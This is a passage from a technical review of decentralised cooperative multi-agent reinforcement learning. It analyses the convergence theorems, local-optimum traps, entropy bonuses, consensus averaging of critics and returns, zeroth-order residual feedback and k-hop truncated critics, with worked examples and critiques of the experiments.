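For any ε, the probability that the team is using an optimal joint policy eventually stays above 1 − ε if γ is small enough and the window and phases are long enough. The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other through some sequence of joint actions. A variant with a fixed standard settles on an optimal policy with probability 1, but only if someone sets the standard in advance, above the cost of the best policies and below the cost of all others.

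The simulation uses two agents with two actions each, and a system with a low-cost state and a high-cost state. To leave the high-cost state, both agents must incur a cost of 13 for a step instead of 10. With the paper's discount factor of 0.8, the optimal policy has a total cost of 19.4 from the high-cost state. Always choosing action 1 is also an equilibrium, but its total cost is 43.6. In one configuration, with phases of 10,000 steps, the agents used the optimal joint policy 63.8 per cent of the time at γ = 0.05 and 97.2 per cent at γ = 0.001.

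Nothing suggests that this scales. For an idealised version of the procedure, the proof bounds the share of phases that the team spends on optimal policies from below by

1 − Σγᵢ / (Σγᵢ + ∏ κᵢ/|Πᵢ|)

where |Πᵢ| is the number of deterministic policies open to agent i. For the configuration that reached 97.2 per cent, the bound is only about 24 per cent, because it gives no credit for the help that best replies provide. With ten states and four actions, each agent has about a million policies. Two agents with κ = 0.1 would then hit on a particular pair at random with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴ per phase, and γ would have to be of that order or smaller for the bound to be useful.

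Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that agents that see the global state can learn a globally optimal joint policy with high probability, though their main theorem does not guarantee that the agents settle on it permanently. Amato's footnote that no known multi-agent algorithm has guaranteed convergence to a global optimum is therefore too sweeping for such agents. The proof does not extend to agents with local observations. Even if its teammates' policies are fixed, an agent with local observations faces a POMDP, and Q-learning on its latest observation is not guaranteed to find the best response to them.

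### A trap with nothing hidden

Policy-gradient methods show that non-stationarity is not the only obstacle. If all agents update at the same time and on the same episodes, their separate gradients are exactly the components of the gradient of the team's return, a result Amato traces to work from 2000. The team then follows the same gradient as a central trainer adjusting the same local policies. Under mild conditions it reaches a local optimum, which may not be the best joint policy.

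The local optimum can be a poor one. In the matching game, let p be the probability that agent 1 chooses a. The team's expected reward is

J(p, q) = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + 3pq

and its slopes are ∂J/∂p = 3q − 1 and ∂J/∂q = 3p − 1. Agent 1 gains by choosing a more often only if agent 2 chooses a more than a third of the time, and vice versa.

If both agents start at 0.3, J is 0.67 and both slopes are −0.1. Both agents therefore choose a less often, which makes the slopes steeper, and they end at p = q = 0 with a reward of 1. If both start at 0.5, J is 0.75, both slopes are +0.5, and the agents end at p = q = 1 with a reward of 2. For small, exact gradient steps in p and q, the line p + q = 2/3 separates the two outcomes, so two-ninths of all possible starting points lead to the lower reward.

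A central controller would not get stuck. It could choose the probability x of each pair of actions directly, which makes its expected reward 2x(a,a) + x(b,b). This function is linear, so the controller can always improve by moving probability from two b's to two a's. Two separate agents making the same shift gradually will sometimes choose different actions. If both raise their probability of choosing a from 0 to 0.1, the expected reward drops from 1 to 0.83.

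Zhang and colleagues measure what remains for one agent to gain with the Nash gap:

NashGapᵢ(θ) = sup J(πᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ) − J(θ)

Here θ is the current joint policy, θ₋ᵢ is the policies of all agents except i, and "sup" is the highest value that agent i can reach or approach with any available policy πᵢ′. At p = q = 0 the gap is zero for both agents, since a change by agent 1 alone gives 1 − p, yet the team earns only half of what it could. The loss can be larger in other games. In a two-action game that Yongacoglu and colleagues describe, the best joint policy costs −A per step, an inferior equilibrium costs A, and a mismatch costs A + 1. The total costs of the two equilibria differ by 2A/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so the difference grows without limit as A increases.

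In the matching game, each agent's reward depends on the other's action, so the game is not strictly a networked problem. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a version in which each agent's reward depends only on its own state and action. In state A, action b gives a reward of 1 and usually keeps the agent in A, while action a gives no reward and usually moves it to state B. An agent in B can reach state C, where the reward is 10, only when the other agent is also in B. Otherwise it mostly stays in B without reward.

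If both agents always choose a in state A, the team averages 6.18 per step, compared with 1.87 if both always choose b. But when both rarely choose a, each agent's slope is about −4.69, because an agent that tries a more often gives up a sure reward of 1 and then usually waits alone. The loss is proportional to the agent's probability of trying a, while the gain from meeting in B is roughly proportional to the product of both agents' probabilities, which is far smaller when both are near zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that exact gradient ascent converges to the worse policy from any starting point close enough to it.

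### A zero gradient at the worst policy

With hidden information, a zero gradient does not even imply a zero Nash gap. Zhang and colleagues show this with an agent that always receives the same observation. It chooses between ℓ and r, and its action moves a hidden state:

| Hidden state | Reward | Next state after ℓ | Next state after r |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | L | M |
| M | 0 | L | R |
| R | 1 | M | R |

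A second agent carries the hidden state but has no choices to make. Since the first agent cannot tell the states apart, its whole policy is one number, the probability p of choosing ℓ. In the long run, the team's average reward is

J(p) = 1 − p(1 − p) / (1 − p(1 − p))

At p = 1/2 the system spends a third of its time in each state, and the reward J is 2/3. In state L, action ℓ is better than the policy's average by 1/3. In R it is worse by 1/3, and in M it makes no difference. The agent's gradient averages these effects over the three states, so it is zero. But at p = 1/4 the reward is 10/13, or about 0.77, and it approaches 1 as p approaches either 0 or 1. The Nash gap at p = 1/2 is therefore 1/3.

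The gradients cancel because the policy cannot depend on the hidden state, so a perfect critic would not help. An agent that saw the state could raise the probability of ℓ in L and lower it in R, and both gradients would be nonzero.

In this example, p = 1/2 is the minimum of J, because J falls as the product p(1 − p) rises and the product is largest there. Exact gradient ascent that starts at p = 1/2 never leaves, and a policy with equal initial parameters does start there. But as soon as p moves to 0.49 or 0.51, the gradient pushes it further away, towards a reward of 1. Learning from sampled rewards constantly causes such small changes in p. The example therefore proves that a zero gradient guarantees nothing about how good a policy is, but it doesn't prove that noisy learning would stay at this policy. The matching game is better evidence of a lasting trap, since its inferior outcome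 is a true local maximum.

### Entropy as a remedy, and its price

To remove such traps, Zhang and colleagues add a bonus for randomness to the objective:

J(θ) + ι Σᵢ Σₛ ωᵢ(s) h(πᵢ(· | s)), where h(π) = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a)

The function h is the entropy of a policy. It is zero if the policy always picks the same action in a state and largest if all actions are equally likely. The number ι sets the strength of the bonus, and ωᵢ(s) is the fixed weight on agent i's local state s. Because the weights do not depend on how often the agent visits each state, the agent can compute the gradient of its own bonus exactly, without exchanging messages with other agents.

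Entropy curves downwards everywhere, so adding enough of it can remove the valleys between peaks. In the matching game, J curves upwards by at most 3 in any direction in the (p, q) plane, and the entropy bonus curves downwards by at least 4ι. Once ι exceeds 3/4, their sum has a single peak, which gradient ascent reaches from any starting point.

The general theorem requires the smallest state weight to be positive and its product with ι to exceed a bound on the upward curvature of J. It also assumes, without proof, that every action keeps a probability of at least some δ > 0 throughout learning. The influence of the starting state must fade over time under every policy, and the influence of other agents must fade with distance. Under these conditions, the gap between the last policy's value and the best value of the modified objective shrinks geometrically, down to a floor set by sampling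 and approximation errors. The rate is proportional to δ², so learning may be slow if some actions become rare. Without the bonus, Zhang and colleagues guarantee only a small gradient, up to similar errors.

The price is that the team now maximises a different objective. In the matching game, the single peak has p = q, with p = 1/(1 + exp(−(3p − 1)/ι)). Solving this equation gives:

| Entropy weight ι | Each agent's probability of a | Team's expected reward J |
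|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

At a weight of 1, the team escapes the trap but earns 1.33 instead of 2. The theorem requires a weight above 1.5, which is more than this game needs. At those weights, the team earns less than the 1 it would have earned in the trap.

The remedy does even worse for the blind agent, because both the entropy and the probability of being in the unrewarded state M are highest at p = 1/2. For any ι above 8/9, this worst possible policy becomes the only maximum of the modified objective. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees the best value of the modified objective, not of J. Zhang and colleagues call strong entropy a remedy, not a universal fix.

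A team could try to recover the loss after training. In the matching game with ι = 1, each agent prefers a, so they would earn 2 if both took their most likely action. Lowering ι slowly to zero would also lead them there. The guarantee covers neither step, and lowering ι can lead to a suboptimal result. Suppose each agent has a third action c, and the reward is 2 if both choose a, −10 if only one does, and 1 otherwise. When the entropy bonus is large, each agent chooses almost uniformly. With such a partner, a averages −6 and the other two actions about −2.7. Both agents therefore lean away from a, and as the bonus shrinks they settle on actions that earn 1.

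## Estimating the team's return by averaging with neighbours

Agents with private rewards can estimate the team's return without a central computer by using consensus, which means repeatedly averaging with their neighbours. Independent learners lack such an estimate. Consensus methods differ mainly in what the agents average, which determines how much of the system each agent has to see.

### Averaging critics

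In the consensus actor-critic that Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, the agents average the parameters of their critics. Each agent i has its own policy with parameters θᵢ, its own critic Q(s, a; ωᵢ) with parameters ωᵢ, and a running average r̂ᵢ of its own rewards. The team maximises its long-run average reward, so Q measures by how much the rewards that follow a joint action exceed that average in total. At every step:

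1. Agent i observes the new state s′ and its own reward rᵢ, and moves r̂ᵢ a little towards rᵢ.
2. It chooses its next action and observes the new joint action a′.
3. It computes its prediction error, eᵢ = rᵢ − r̂ᵢ + Q(s′, a′; ωᵢ) − Q(s, a; ωᵢ), and adjusts ωᵢ to reduce it.
4. It compares the critic's value for the joint action a with the average value over its own possible actions, holding the other agents' actions fixed. If a is better, it makes its own part of a more likely.
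5. It sends ωᵢ to its neighbours and replaces ωᵢ with a weighted average of its own and their parameters.

No agent reveals its reward directly, yet every critic comes to estimate the value of the team's average reward. The reason is easiest to see if the critic is linear, which means that Q is a weighted sum of features φ(s, a) with weights ω. All agents see the same s and a, so they all compute the same features. With learning rate β and bars for averages over the agents, the average parameter vector ω̄ then changes at each step by

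β φ(s, a) [ r̄ − r̂̄ + (φ(s′, a′) − φ(s, a)) · ω̄ ]

A central critic that received the average reward would make the same update. The averaging in step 5 keeps the individual critics close to ω̄.

The argument fails if each critic receives a different local observation, because the agents' features then differ and ω̄ no longer follows the update of any central critic. The method therefore needs the global state and the joint action.

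For linear critics and fixed policies, Zhang and colleagues prove that all the critics converge to the limit that a single learner with access to every reward would reach. When the policies also learn, but more slowly than the critics, they converge to a point where the critics' estimate of the gradient is zero. This point is close to a local optimum only if the linear critic represents Q well. There is no such proof for neural networks, whose value estimates can diverge even with a single agent.

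A second version of the algorithm uses the value of the state, V(s), instead of Q(s, a), so the agents do not have to wait for the next joint action. However, they must also learn and average a model of the team's mean reward, because one agent's reward is not a sample of that mean. The model takes the current joint action as input, so the agents must still observe that action.

*Finite-Sample Analysis For Decentralized Batch Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning With Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) makes the same assumptions about what agents see but works with a finite amount of stored data. The error in the learned Q depends on the flexibility of the critic and the number of samples and iterations. Decentralised computation adds an error that a single learner would not have.

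### One number per episode

Zhang and Zavlanos do without a shared critic. Their method is zeroth-order, which means that it estimates the gradient from measured returns alone. Each agent changes its policy at random, checks whether the team's return rose, and adjusts its policy accordingly. Episode k has five stages:

1. Each agent i draws a random vector uᵢ with one standard normal entry for every parameter of its policy. It does not need to tell anyone what it drew.
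2. All agents act for a fixed number of steps with the perturbed parameters θᵢ + δuᵢ, where the small number δ sets the size of the perturbation.
3. Each agent adds up its own discounted rewards to obtain its own return Jᵢ.
4. The agents average these returns with their neighbours for N_c rounds. Agent i ends with μᵢ(k), its estimate of the team's mean return.
5. Each agent updates its policy, with step size α:

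θᵢ ← θᵢ + α · [ μᵢ(k) − μᵢ(k−1) ] / δ · uᵢ

The agent moves its parameters in the direction it just tried if the estimated return is higher than in the previous episode, and in the opposite direction if it is lower.

Suppose that δ is 0.1, the entry of uᵢ for one parameter is 0.5, and the agent's estimate has risen from −2.0 to −1.7. The estimated slope is 0.3 / 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the agent raises the parameter by 1.5α. An older method, the one-point estimator, leaves out the previous episode and would give −1.7 / 0.1 × 0.5 = −8.5. It would lower the parameter after an improvement, because returns in the warehouse problem are never positive. The one-point estimator is still right on average, because it moves the parameter further after a worse return, but its individual steps are large and often point the wrong way. *Can a One-Point Feedback Zeroth-order Algorithm Achieve Linear Dimension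 Dependent Sample Complexity?* (Ye and Chang, 2025) shows that the mean squared size of the one-point estimate contains a term proportional to (J/δ)², which dominates when δ is small.

Subtracting the previous estimate, a technique called residual feedback, does not bias the update, because the agent already has μᵢ(k−1) before it draws uᵢ, and uᵢ averages zero. *A New One-Point Residual-Feedback Oracle For Black-Box Learning and Control* (Zhang, Zhou and Ji, 2020) introduced the technique for a single learner. The main alternative, the two-point estimator, compares the returns at θ + δu and θ − δu. It usually has less noise, but each update takes two policy evaluations, and the agents have to coordinate when to switch between policies.

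### Why no agent needs another's states or actions

The update in stage 5 avoids the factor Q(s, a), which an agent with local observations cannot compute. For small δ, the team's return under the perturbed policies is approximately

J(θ + δu) ≈ J(θ) + δ Σⱼ uⱼ · ∇ⱼJ

Agent i multiplies the measured return by uᵢ/δ. Because the agents draw their perturbations independently, the products of uᵢ with other agents' perturbations average to zero. Within uᵢ, the product of two different entries also averages to zero, and the square of each entry averages to one. The measured return times uᵢ/δ therefore averages to ∇ᵢJ, agent i's part of the team's gradient.

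The other agents' states and actions still affect the result, but through the physical system instead of through messages. If A ships more stock and B runs short less often, B's return rises, and averaging adds part of that rise to A's estimate of the team's return. This gives A evidence that its change helped, but not where or why. The agents exchange only returns and averages of returns, which can still disclose something about private rewards.

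This method gives each agent a noisy learning signal. In a team of sixteen whose policy gradients are equally large, each agent's perturbation causes only a sixteenth of the variance in the return that comes from all the perturbations. The warehouse policies use nine parameters for each direction in which stock can move along a link, or at least 432 for the whole team. Each episode provides only one return estimate per agent to guide the updates to all these parameters, whereas an actor-critic method can learn from every step.

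Returns that an agent can't influence also add noise to its updates. For methods with critics, Syed and Bai prove that using only the agents whose information matters lowers the total variance of the gradient estimate.

### Three agents in a chain

A small example shows how the averaging in stage 4 works. Three agents form a chain, and their returns are 9, 3 and 0, with a mean of 4. Zhang and colleagues suggest Metropolis weights, which an agent can work out from its own and its neighbours' numbers of links:

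wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + the larger of the two agents' numbers of links)

Each agent gives the remaining weight to its own number. In the chain, the middle agent has two links, so each link has a weight of 1/3. The end agents keep a weight of 2/3 and the middle agent keeps 1/3. After one round, agent 1 holds 2/3 × 9 + 1/3 × 3 = 7.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
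| 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5.33 | 4 | 2.67 | 1.33 |

The mean stays at 4 because the weights each agent uses add up to 1, and so do the weights given to each agent's number across the network. If even one agent does not average, the mean can change.

For N agents whose returns lie between J_min and J_max, Zhang and Zavlanos bound the combined error after N_c rounds, measured as the square root of the sum of squared errors, by

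ρ^(N_c) · √N · (J_max − J_min)

The factor ρ depends on the network and the weights. In the chain of three it is 2/3. For a chain of n agents with the same link weights, it is 1 − (2/3)(1 − cos(π/n)), which is about 0.987 for n = 16. One round removes 1.3 per cent of the part of the error that fades most slowly, and cutting that part tenfold takes 179 rounds. If the warehouses could also send messages along their four-by-four grid, with a weight of 1/5 on every link, the same reduction would take 19 rounds.

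Stopping too early also changes what each agent maximises. After one round, agent 1's estimate is 2/3 J₁ + 1/3 J₂, so on average it adjusts its policy to raise that sum and ignores agent 3's return. After two rounds, the weights on J₁, J₂ and J₃ are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. With no averaging, agent 1 is an independent learner that maximises its own return. In general, agent i's average step follows Σⱼ vᵢⱼ ∇ᵢJⱼ, up to the effect of δ, where vᵢⱼ is the weight of agent j's return in agent i's final estimate. This step matches the team's gradient whatever the returns are only if every vᵢⱼ equals 1/N.

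### Smoothing, unfinished averaging and noise

The agents never measure the return of the policy θ itself, only the returns of randomly perturbed policies around it. On average they therefore climb a smoothed objective,

J_δ(θ) = E[ J(θ + δu) ]

If the return changes by at most L per unit of distance in parameter space, J_δ differs from J by at most δL√d, where d is the total number of parameters in all the policies. For 432 parameters, this bound is about 21δL. A smaller δ therefore keeps the smoothed objective closer to the real one.

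But a smaller δ makes the other errors worse, because the update divides them by δ. The estimated return contains a consensus error, which shrinks as ρ^(N_c), and noise from random demand and random actions. Zhang and Zavlanos assume that the variance of this noise is at most σ². If a perturbation entry is 1, an error of 0.2 in the estimated change in return becomes an error of 2 in the slope when δ is 0.1 and 20 when δ is 0.01. Averaging over episodes reduces the noise, but halving δ means the agents need about four times as many episodes to reduce it to the same level.

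Part of the consensus error cancels when an agent subtracts its previous estimate. For example, one agent's return may always be 5 units above the team's mean because it serves an easy site, and the subtraction removes this constant gap. But the unequal weights vᵢⱼ cause a lasting bias that only more rounds or a better-connected network can remove.

### Value tracking

In the basic method, the averaging starts again from the agents' own returns in every episode. Value tracking lets the agents keep their earlier progress. Agent i starts the averaging in episode k from

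μᵢ(k−1) + Jᵢ(k) − Jᵢ(k−1)

which is its last estimate of the team's return plus the change in its own return.

In the chain of three, suppose the agents hold estimates of 7, 4 and 1 after one round of averaging in the first episode. In the next episode, agent 3's return rises from 0 to 3 while the others stay at 9 and 3, so the team's mean is 5. Without tracking, the agents start from 9, 3 and 3, and one round gives 7, 5 and 3. With tracking, they start from 7, 4 and 4, and one round gives 6, 5 and 4. Tracking reduces the largest error from 2 to 1. The mean of the three estimates is 5 either way, and Zhang and Zavlanos prove that tracking always preserves the mean.

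Better estimates of the return do not always lead to better updates, because residual feedback uses the change in an agent's estimate, not its level. In this example, the team's mean return has risen by 1. Agent 1's estimate stays at 7 without tracking. With tracking, it falls from 7 to 6 as the old error is corrected, which looks like a worse result. The one-point estimator uses the level directly, so tracking can help it more.

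Tracking also leaves the weights vᵢⱼ unchanged. The old estimates can carry information about a distant agent, but that information comes from earlier episodes and does not show whether the current perturbation helped.

### What the two theorems guarantee

Zhang and Zavlanos prove two convergence theorems, one without value tracking and one with it. Both theorems assume that the return is Lipschitz (the constant L above exists), that each agent's measured return is correct on average and has bounded variance, that the communication graph is connected and fixed, and that the averaging preserves the mean. The theorem without tracking also requires every agent's return to lie between J_min and J_max.

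Let ε_J be the permitted gap between J and J_δ, and ε the target for the squared gradient. For K episodes, both theorems set δ = ε_J / (L√d) and α = ε_J^1.5 / (4 d^1.5 L² √K). They guarantee that

(1/K) Σₖ E‖∇J_δ(θₖ)‖² ≤ O( d^1.5 ε_J^(−1.5) K^(−0.5) ) + ε/2

The first term fades as the number of episodes grows, and the second remains because the averaging is never complete. The theorems differ in the amount of averaging they require. Without value tracking, N_c must be large enough that

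ρ^(N_c) ≤ √ε ε_J / ( √2 d^1.5 L (J_max − J_min) )

With value tracking, N_c must satisfy two conditions:

ρ^(N_c) ≤ 1 / (2√2)

ρ^(2N_c) ≤ ε / ( 2G²ε_J + 64(d+4)² d L² + 32 d³ L² σ² / ε_J² )

where G² is a bound on the mean squared size of the gradient estimates. The range of the returns no longer appears, but the noise σ does. Zhang and Zavlanos argue that σ is often much smaller than the range, so that tracking needs fewer rounds.

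The required numbers of averaging rounds and episodes are large for a chain of sixteen warehouses with 432 parameters, L = 1, returns within a range of 1, and ε = ε_J = 0.1. With link weights of 1/3, the theorem without tracking requires about 1,000 rounds of averaging per episode. The theorem with tracking still requires about 970 when σ = 0.1, because other terms in the condition do not shrink with σ and the number of rounds depends only on a logarithm. If the constant hidden in the O were 1, bringing the first term down to 0.05 would take about 3 × 10¹³ episodes. Training may need fewer rounds and episodes, since these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, but the theorems guarantee little for a run of realistic length.

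The theorems bound the gradient of the smoothed objective J_δ, averaged over all episodes, so the result concerns approximate stationary points. They do not prove the abstract's claim of convergence to "a neighborhood of the global optimal policy". The paper's list of contributions correctly refers to a stationary point. Such a point can be a poor outcome, like the pair of b's in the matching game. Even if J_δ is close to the original objective everywhere, their gradients can be quite different, so a point that is nearly stationary for one may not be for the other. A bound on the average over episodes also does not guarantee that the last policy is good.

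### The test on sixteen warehouses

In the test on the four-by-four grid of warehouses, each episode lasted 30 steps, and the agents did one round of averaging per episode along their communication chain (N_c = 1). Zhang and Zavlanos tuned the step sizes for fast convergence and ran each version of the algorithm ten times.

Residual feedback learned faster than the one-point estimator, varied less between runs and ended with better policies, both with and without value tracking. Value tracking made the one-point estimator more stable and improved its policies. With residual feedback and a constant step size, value tracking did not change the level the team reached, as the three-agent example suggests. It sped up learning when the step size shrank over time.

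The test is far from meeting the theorems' conditions. With link weights of 1/3, the condition ρ^(N_c) ≤ 1/(2√2) alone requires at least 81 rounds, whatever accuracy the user wants. The reward for a shortage, −mᵢ², has no lower limit and gets steeper as the shortage grows, so returns are bounded and Lipschitz, as the theorems assume, only if shortages stay within some range. Cutting episodes off at 30 steps matters much less, because with a discount factor of 0.75 later rewards carry only about 0.02 per cent of the total weight.

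With one round of averaging, a warehouse's estimate uses at most three current returns, its own and those of its neighbours in the chain. On average, it therefore gets no credit for the direct effect of its shipments on a grid partner that is not its neighbour in the chain. The experiment shows that the team can improve with very little communication, but it does not test whether the agents can learn from the team's mean return.

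Zhang and Zavlanos also compare only variants of one method, and report no results for independent learners, a central trainer or the consensus actor-critic. The experiment is good evidence that residual feedback is better than the one-point estimator on this problem. It does not show how close the policies came to the best possible ones, or whether even the single round of averaging helped.

### Averaging targets under partial observation

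Another way to cope with local observations is to keep the critics and average their training targets. In *Networked Agents in the Dark* (Varela, Sardinha and Melo, 2025), each agent computes the usual target for its critic, yᵢ = rᵢ + γV(oᵢ′), where oᵢ′ is its next observation. After an episode, neighbours average their targets for each time step, and each agent trains its critic on the averaged targets. The critic still takes only local observations as input, but it learns to predict the team's return. The agents send one number per time step instead of one per episode, which lets them judge individual actions. They also average the parameters of their critics and policies from time to time.

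Varela and colleagues compared this method, DNA-MARL, with three alternatives in six simulated tasks, running each method ten times on each task. In the hard foraging task, three agents that can see two cells around them collect fruit that they often can't lift alone. In tag, three agents chase a faster one, and only the agent that catches it earns a reward. In spread, three agents move towards landmarks and must avoid collisions. The table gives the highest average returns during training in these three tasks. Higher is better, so the best score in the last column is the one closest to zero.

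| Training method | Foraging, hard | Tag | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central critic with all observations | 0.53 | 26.63 | −92.19 |
| DNA-MARL | 0.52 | 26.09 | −91.96 |
| Averaging critics, as in the 2018 algorithm | 0.41 | 19.63 | −93.49 |
| Independent learners | 0.45 | 19.10 | −94.39 |

DNA-MARL almost matches the central critic. Averaging the critics alone does worse than independent learning in all three foraging tasks. This result does not contradict the 2018 theorem, which assumes a global view and linear critics, but it shows that the algorithm cannot be moved unchanged to local observations and neural networks. In a further test, adding the averaged targets to the averaged critics raised the score considerably in tag and somewhat in hard foraging.

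The evidence is weaker for the version based on Q-learning. It beat independent Q-learning in foraging but not clearly in tag, where it scored 15.77 to independent Q-learning's 15.54. A central method reached 23.27 in tag. In a task where two agents guard a landmark from a third, independent learners averaged higher, at 13.61 to its 12.51. Varela and colleagues do not prove that their method converges. Averaging policy parameters also requires all agents to have the same set of actions, so it can't be used for warehouses with different numbers of neighbours unless someone first gives them a common format.

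Some recent methods apply consensus to other quantities. In *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025), agents average the parameters of neural-network critics after each update, as in the 2018 method, but train on their own stored experience. In *Distributed scalable coupled policy algorithm for networked multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025), agents use consensus to estimate one another's policy parameters. In *Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Settings under Partially Observable Environments*, neighbours combine their beliefs about the hidden state.

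### Newer zeroth-order methods

Ye and Chang proved much better bounds for the centralised form of residual feedback. For a smooth objective that may have several peaks, and without noise, their bound on the number of evaluations is proportional to d, the number of parameters, rather than d³ as in the earlier analysis. With 432 parameters, this is smaller by a factor of about 187,000, ignoring constants. With noise, the bound falls from d⁴ to d². However, Ye and Chang point out that reusing the previous evaluation does little to reduce variance when evaluations are noisy. The previous return contains its own noise, and subtracting it adds that noise to the update. In the warehouse problem, residual feedback therefore removes the large constant part of the return but not the fluctuations caused by random demand.

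The improvement does not carry over directly to separate agents. Ye and Chang replace normally distributed perturbations with ones from a uniform distribution tied to a ball around the current parameters. Drawing a joint direction of fixed length requires the length of the whole joint vector, which no single agent knows. *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps normal perturbations, because each agent can draw its own part without coordination.

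*Federated Policy Gradient for Dynamic Consensus* (2026) applies a zeroth-order method to 25 identical, initially unstable linear systems that communicate over a network. In 20 trials, the systems became stable after about 220 gradient steps, and the cost fell by more than twelve orders of magnitude. Much of this fall is due to the unstable start, because an unstable system's cost grows exponentially over time. The result shows that zeroth-order learning can find a stabilising controller in a larger network, but identical linear systems are much simpler than warehouses with different neighbours and demands.

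Dai and colleagues remove both the numerical reward and the averaging of returns. In each update, the team runs its current and perturbed policies many times. For each pair of runs, agent i collects the states and actions of all agents within k links and asks evaluators which run they prefer. The agent uses the share who prefer the perturbed run to estimate the difference in its neighbourhood's return, then divides this estimate by δ and multiplies it by its own perturbation. The method loses the main advantage of Zhang and Zavlanos's approach, since agents have to share states and actions with others nearby.

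As before, a larger δ increases the smoothing bias, while a smaller δ magnifies the errors in the evaluators' answers. Dai and colleagues assume that the gradient of J changes smoothly, so their theorem bounds that gradient and not only the gradient of a smoothed objective. The theorem still guarantees only an approximate stationary point. Halving the target for the squared gradient multiplies the number of judgements in the bound by at least 32.

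In a test with four agents on a five-by-five grid, the method's average return over five runs was close to the best possible and higher than that of two other methods. It also beat both methods in a predator-prey task with twenty agents. Each update in the four-agent test used 500 pairs of runs, with 1,000 judgements per pair for each agent, or two million judgements for the team. People could not supply that many, but Dai and colleagues also allow a trained preference model to make the judgements.

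The theorem does not explain this success. In the four-agent test, each agent looked one link away and 20 steps ahead, with a discount factor of 0.9. At these settings, the bound on the error from ignoring everything further away is 417BR per agent, although the true gradient can never be larger than 100BR. Here R limits the size of the rewards, and B limits how sharply the log-probabilities of actions respond to the policy parameters.

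## Learning from nearby agents only

In the method of Dai and colleagues, each agent ignores everything more than k links away. Qu and colleagues showed that this works when influence fades with distance in the coupling graph, because an agent can then estimate its future rewards from the states and actions in its k-hop neighbourhood. This makes the difficulty of learning depend on the number of agents in that neighbourhood rather than the size of the whole network.

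### Why influence fades with distance

Let Qᵢ(s, a) be agent i's own expected return after joint action a in global state s. The team's Q(s, a) is the average of these individual values. Each Qᵢ still depends on the whole system, but perhaps only weakly on its distant parts. Qu and colleagues define exponential decay as the property that, for some constants c and ρ < 1,

|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s′, a′)| ≤ c ρ^(k+1)

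whenever (s, a) and (s′, a′) are identical within k links of agent i. The inequality must hold for every agent, every distance k and every joint policy.

If rewards are discounted and each agent's policy uses only its own state, the property always holds with ρ = γ. The reason can be seen by comparing two copies of a network that start with the same states and actions within k links of agent i but differ elsewhere.

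1. An agent's next state depends only on itself and its direct neighbours. After one step, the states within k − 1 links of agent i therefore have the same probabilities in both copies.
2. Those agents choose their actions from their own states, so their actions have the same probabilities too.
3. The matching region shrinks by one link per step. Agent i's expected rewards are the same in both copies up to and including step k.
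4. From step k + 1 on, they may differ. If rewards lie between 0 and r̄, the discounted differences add up to at most r̄(γ^(k+1) + γ^(k+2) + …) = r̄γ^(k+1)/(1 − γ).

This bound needs no assumption about how strongly the agents affect each other, but it is weak. With rewards up to 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent's return lies between 0 and 10:

| k | Bound on the error | Agents within k links on a long path | Agents within k links on a large grid |
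|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 7 | 25 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 21 | 221 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 41 | 841 |
| 43 | 0.1 | 87 | 3,785 |

An agent that always guessed a return of 5 would never be wrong by more than 5, so the bound is not useful until k reaches 6. For the sixteen warehouses, with a discount factor of 0.75, the bound at k = 3 is still 32 per cent of the full scale, even though a central warehouse's neighbourhood already contains 15 of the 16. If influence fades no faster than the discount factor, the approach is useful only in networks much wider than this one.

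### The algorithm

A truncated value function Q̂ᵢ takes only the states and actions within k links of agent i as input. It can fill in the rest with any fixed guess or weighted average, and its error is still at most cρ^(k+1). Up to a constant factor, agent i's policy gradient is then approximately

E[ ∇ᵢ log πᵢ(aᵢ | sᵢ) · (1/n) Σⱼ Q̂ⱼ ]

where n is the number of agents and the sum covers only the agents j within k links of agent i. Including the neighbours' values gives a warehouse credit for the stock it ships to them. Agents further away drop out because their truncated values do not take aᵢ as an input. Multiplied by a number that does not depend on aᵢ, the factor ∇ᵢ log πᵢ averages to zero.

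Qu and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called Scalable Actor Critic. Each round has four stages:

1. All agents keep their policies fixed and act for T steps. Agent i records zᵢ, the states and actions in its k-hop neighbourhood, and its own reward rᵢ.
2. After each step, it updates one entry of its critic table: Q̂ᵢ(zᵢ) ← (1 − α) Q̂ᵢ(zᵢ) + α [ rᵢ + γ Q̂ᵢ(zᵢ′) ].
3. At the end, it obtains the values Q̂ⱼ for each step from the agents within k links and adds them up.
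4. It multiplies each sum by γᵗ/n and by ∇ᵢ log πᵢ(aᵢ | sᵢ), totals the results over the round, and moves its policy parameters in that direction.

At k = 0 each agent uses only its own data, so it is an independent learner. For larger k the agents exchange data during training, but they need no messages to run the trained policies. Agent j computes Q̂ⱼ from data up to k links away, so agent i's update can reflect conditions as far as 2k links from agent i, although agent i never sees them.

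Stage 2 treats the neighbourhood as the whole system, even though agents just outside it also affect what happens next. Qu and colleagues prove that the critic still settles close to the true value, with a lasting error of at most 2cρ^(k+1)/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9, this bound is 200 times the truncation error, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes k = 93 instead of 43.

For the policies, the theorem bounds the squared gradient, averaged over M rounds. One part of the bound shrinks roughly as 1/√M, but another part, 12L²c r̄ρ^(k+1)/(1 − γ)⁵, does not shrink as M grows. Here L limits how sharply the log-probabilities of actions respond to the parameters. With γ = 0.9 and no decay beyond the discount factor, this second part falls below the largest possible squared gradient only once k reaches 67. Even then, the guarantee is about stationary points, not the best joint policy.

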